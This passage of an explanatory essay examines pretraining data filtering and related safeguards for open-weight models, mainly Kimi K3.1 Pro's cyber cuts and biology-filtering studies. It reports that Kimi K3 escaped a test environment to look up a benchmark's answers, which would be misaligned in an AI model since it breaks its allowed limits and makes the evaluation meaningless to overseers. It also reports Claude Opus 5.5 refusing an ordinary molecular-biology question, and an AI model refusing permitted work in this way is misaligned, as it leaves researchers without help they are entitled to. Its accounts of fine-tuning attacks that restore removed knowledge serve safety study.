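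A year earlier, Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also reported that fine-tuning could quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases. Even before fine-tuning, the filtered models contained some useful signals that a simple statistical tool could extract. Righetti and colleagues cite an experiment on Evo 2, a model of DNA, in which fine-tuning on sequences from 110 viruses partly restored the abilities its developers had tried to leave out. They conclude that filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them.

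### Giving the model what it lacks

An attacker may not have to retrain a filtered model, because the model can still use a passage that a user pastes in or a search tool finds. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. When they included the abstract with the question, the filtered models did well.

Circuit breaking helped by disrupting the models' ability to use dangerous passages. Combining it with filtering protected the models against several kinds of attack better than either method alone. But when the team fine-tuned the models and also supplied the passages, every defence it had tried failed.

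O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for a passage can also read it, so the model may not add much. This is convincing for a single fact, but less so for a long project, where a model might combine dozens of papers and explain them to someone who couldn't follow them unaided. AI agents can also do the searching. Constantin (2026) mentions in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and went online to find a benchmark's answers. A filtered model with similar skills could presumably look up what its developer had removed, if the information was on the web.

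Filtering therefore protects best against knowledge that is hard to find and hard to explain in a few pages. Much of the knowledge a hacker needs is easy to find or can be explained in a few pages.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

Moonshot AI tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, worse at hacking before releasing the weights. It announced the model in late October 2026 and had published the weights by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot said it had removed cyber-related material from the training text and from the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding. It kept the material on general coding.

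The company also built a similar version without these cuts and compared the two on its own test of how well they find and exploit software flaws. The table combines the scores that AsiaOne and Constantin reported.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's success rate by 9.5 percentage points. Without them, it would have improved on K3 by 57.2 points, so they prevented about a sixth of the improvement. The released model still succeeded more than twice as often as K3.

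Moonshot said it didn't want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By its own figures, the cuts took K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's rival open model to just below it. This comparison with existing open models has the same weakness as OpenAI's for gpt-oss. Moonshot may also have had a legal motive, since a week earlier China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting AI tools that find vulnerabilities.

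The test is unpublished, so outsiders can't check how hard its tasks were or how closely the two versions matched. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called Moonshot's account of the cuts frank but noted that it appeared in a launch post rather than a technical report.

K3.1 Pro also differs from the models in the two biology studies because Moonshot didn't train it from scratch. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more training after pretraining. Removing data at that stage can limit what the model newly learns, but it can't remove what K3 had already learned about hacking. The 9.5-point difference is therefore weak evidence of what filtering could achieve if a developer applied it from the start. Moonshot also hasn't shown how much fine-tuning it would take to erase the difference.

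AISI has since tested the released model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on three simulated company networks with stronger defences than AISI's older ones. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026), published on 8 December, found that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 and that neither model completed the hardest network. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42, according to Martin (2026) in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*.

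AISI didn't need to jailbreak K3.1 Pro, because it refused none of the tasks. FAR.AI had found that the model refused nearly all direct requests for help with attacks, so its refusals probably depend on how someone presents the work. For tasks like AISI's, the data cut was the only safeguard in the weights that could have limited the model. Even with the cut, K3.1 Pro was as capable as a model Anthropic considered too dangerous for the public. The version without the cut might have done better, but AISI tested only the released one.

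The modest effect isn't surprising, because hacking is hard to separate from programming. Knowledge of how a program handles memory is useful for both fixing memory bugs and exploiting them. Moonshot could have removed more, including texts on debugging and how operating systems work, but that would probably have made the model worse at programming. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. This suggests the cuts didn't seriously damage its coding, though Moonshot's launch figures don't include a coding score for the uncut version.

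### What legitimate users lose

False alarms from classifiers on closed models can stop legitimate work altogether. In September 2026, for example, a researcher and a molecular biologist asked several models about a technique for selectively breaking open human cells in clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, according to bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026). Four leading open-weight models answered, and the biologist scored the best answers from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 85%, compared with 75% for the older Claude Opus 5. The test used only one question, which isn't enough to rank the models.

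A filtered model wouldn't refuse such a question, but it might answer it badly. In one respect this is worse for the user, who would know to look elsewhere after a refusal but may not notice a gap in a confident answer.

The filters in *Deep Ignorance* were deliberately set to remove too much rather than too little, so they must have discarded a lot of ordinary biology. EleutherAI's blog post on the study, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, takes the models' good general performance as a sign that filtering is practical, and expects better filters to remove far less. The protein models lost almost nothing outside virology, and the largest improved slightly at predicting the structure of non-viral proteins. The loss would fall almost entirely on virologists. They could restore the missing skill for under $80, but that low price also makes the filter weak against attackers.

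Removing cybersecurity knowledge from a model weakens it for defenders as well as attackers. At the success rates Moonshot reported, a company that used K3.1 Pro on 200 flaws like those in the test would exploit 162, compared with 181 using the uncut version. Moonshot argues that open models can help organisations secure old software that gets little attention, and the cuts make its model a little less useful for that.

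A closed developer can avoid some of these drawbacks. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping the dangerous knowledge in a separate database and letting the model consult it only for trusted users. A filtered model's ability to use information it is shown then becomes an advantage. Jailbreaking the model would not give other users access to the database. With open weights, however, anyone can connect the model to a database of their own.

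### Newer safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Before researchers tried filtering, most attempts to make open models resist tampering modified the model after pretraining. One method, called TAR, trains the model against simulated attempts to fine-tune it. O'Brien and colleagues did not use it because it was expensive and delicate. Earlier tests had found that it resisted real fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

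Maiwald and colleagues review two newer approaches that act during pretraining. In 2026 Neil Rathi and Alec Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, which should preserve more of the harmless text around a dangerous passage. In tests on models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering suppressed the unwanted subject more strongly in the larger ones. Undoing the filtering's effect took orders of magnitude more compute than undoing safeguards added later.

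It is less clear whether larger models are also harder to restore relative to their original training. In the protein study, larger models needed more fine-tuning data as a share of their original training data, but Rathi and Radford found no such pattern in text models. If they are right about language models, restoring a larger model would still cost more, but mainly because larger models cost more to train in general, and an attacker who can afford to run one may also be able to afford to restore it.

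The other approach, modular pretraining, directs knowledge of a dangerous subject into a small set of parameters during training, so that the developer can delete them before release. Ethan Roland and colleagues tested this in July 2026 on models with up to five billion parameters. One training run gives the developer two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. A jailbreak can't recover the deleted parameters, whereas it might get past the safeguards that are the only difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

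Kimi K3 is about 560 times larger than the biggest model in that experiment. Someone with the right data could also teach a reduced model what was removed. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that developers may also need to control access to the models or to the retraining data. Data controls might work for a few rare pathogens if the sequences aren't already public. They would be much harder to apply to hacking, because security researchers constantly publish new flaws, patches and demonstrations for defenders to use.
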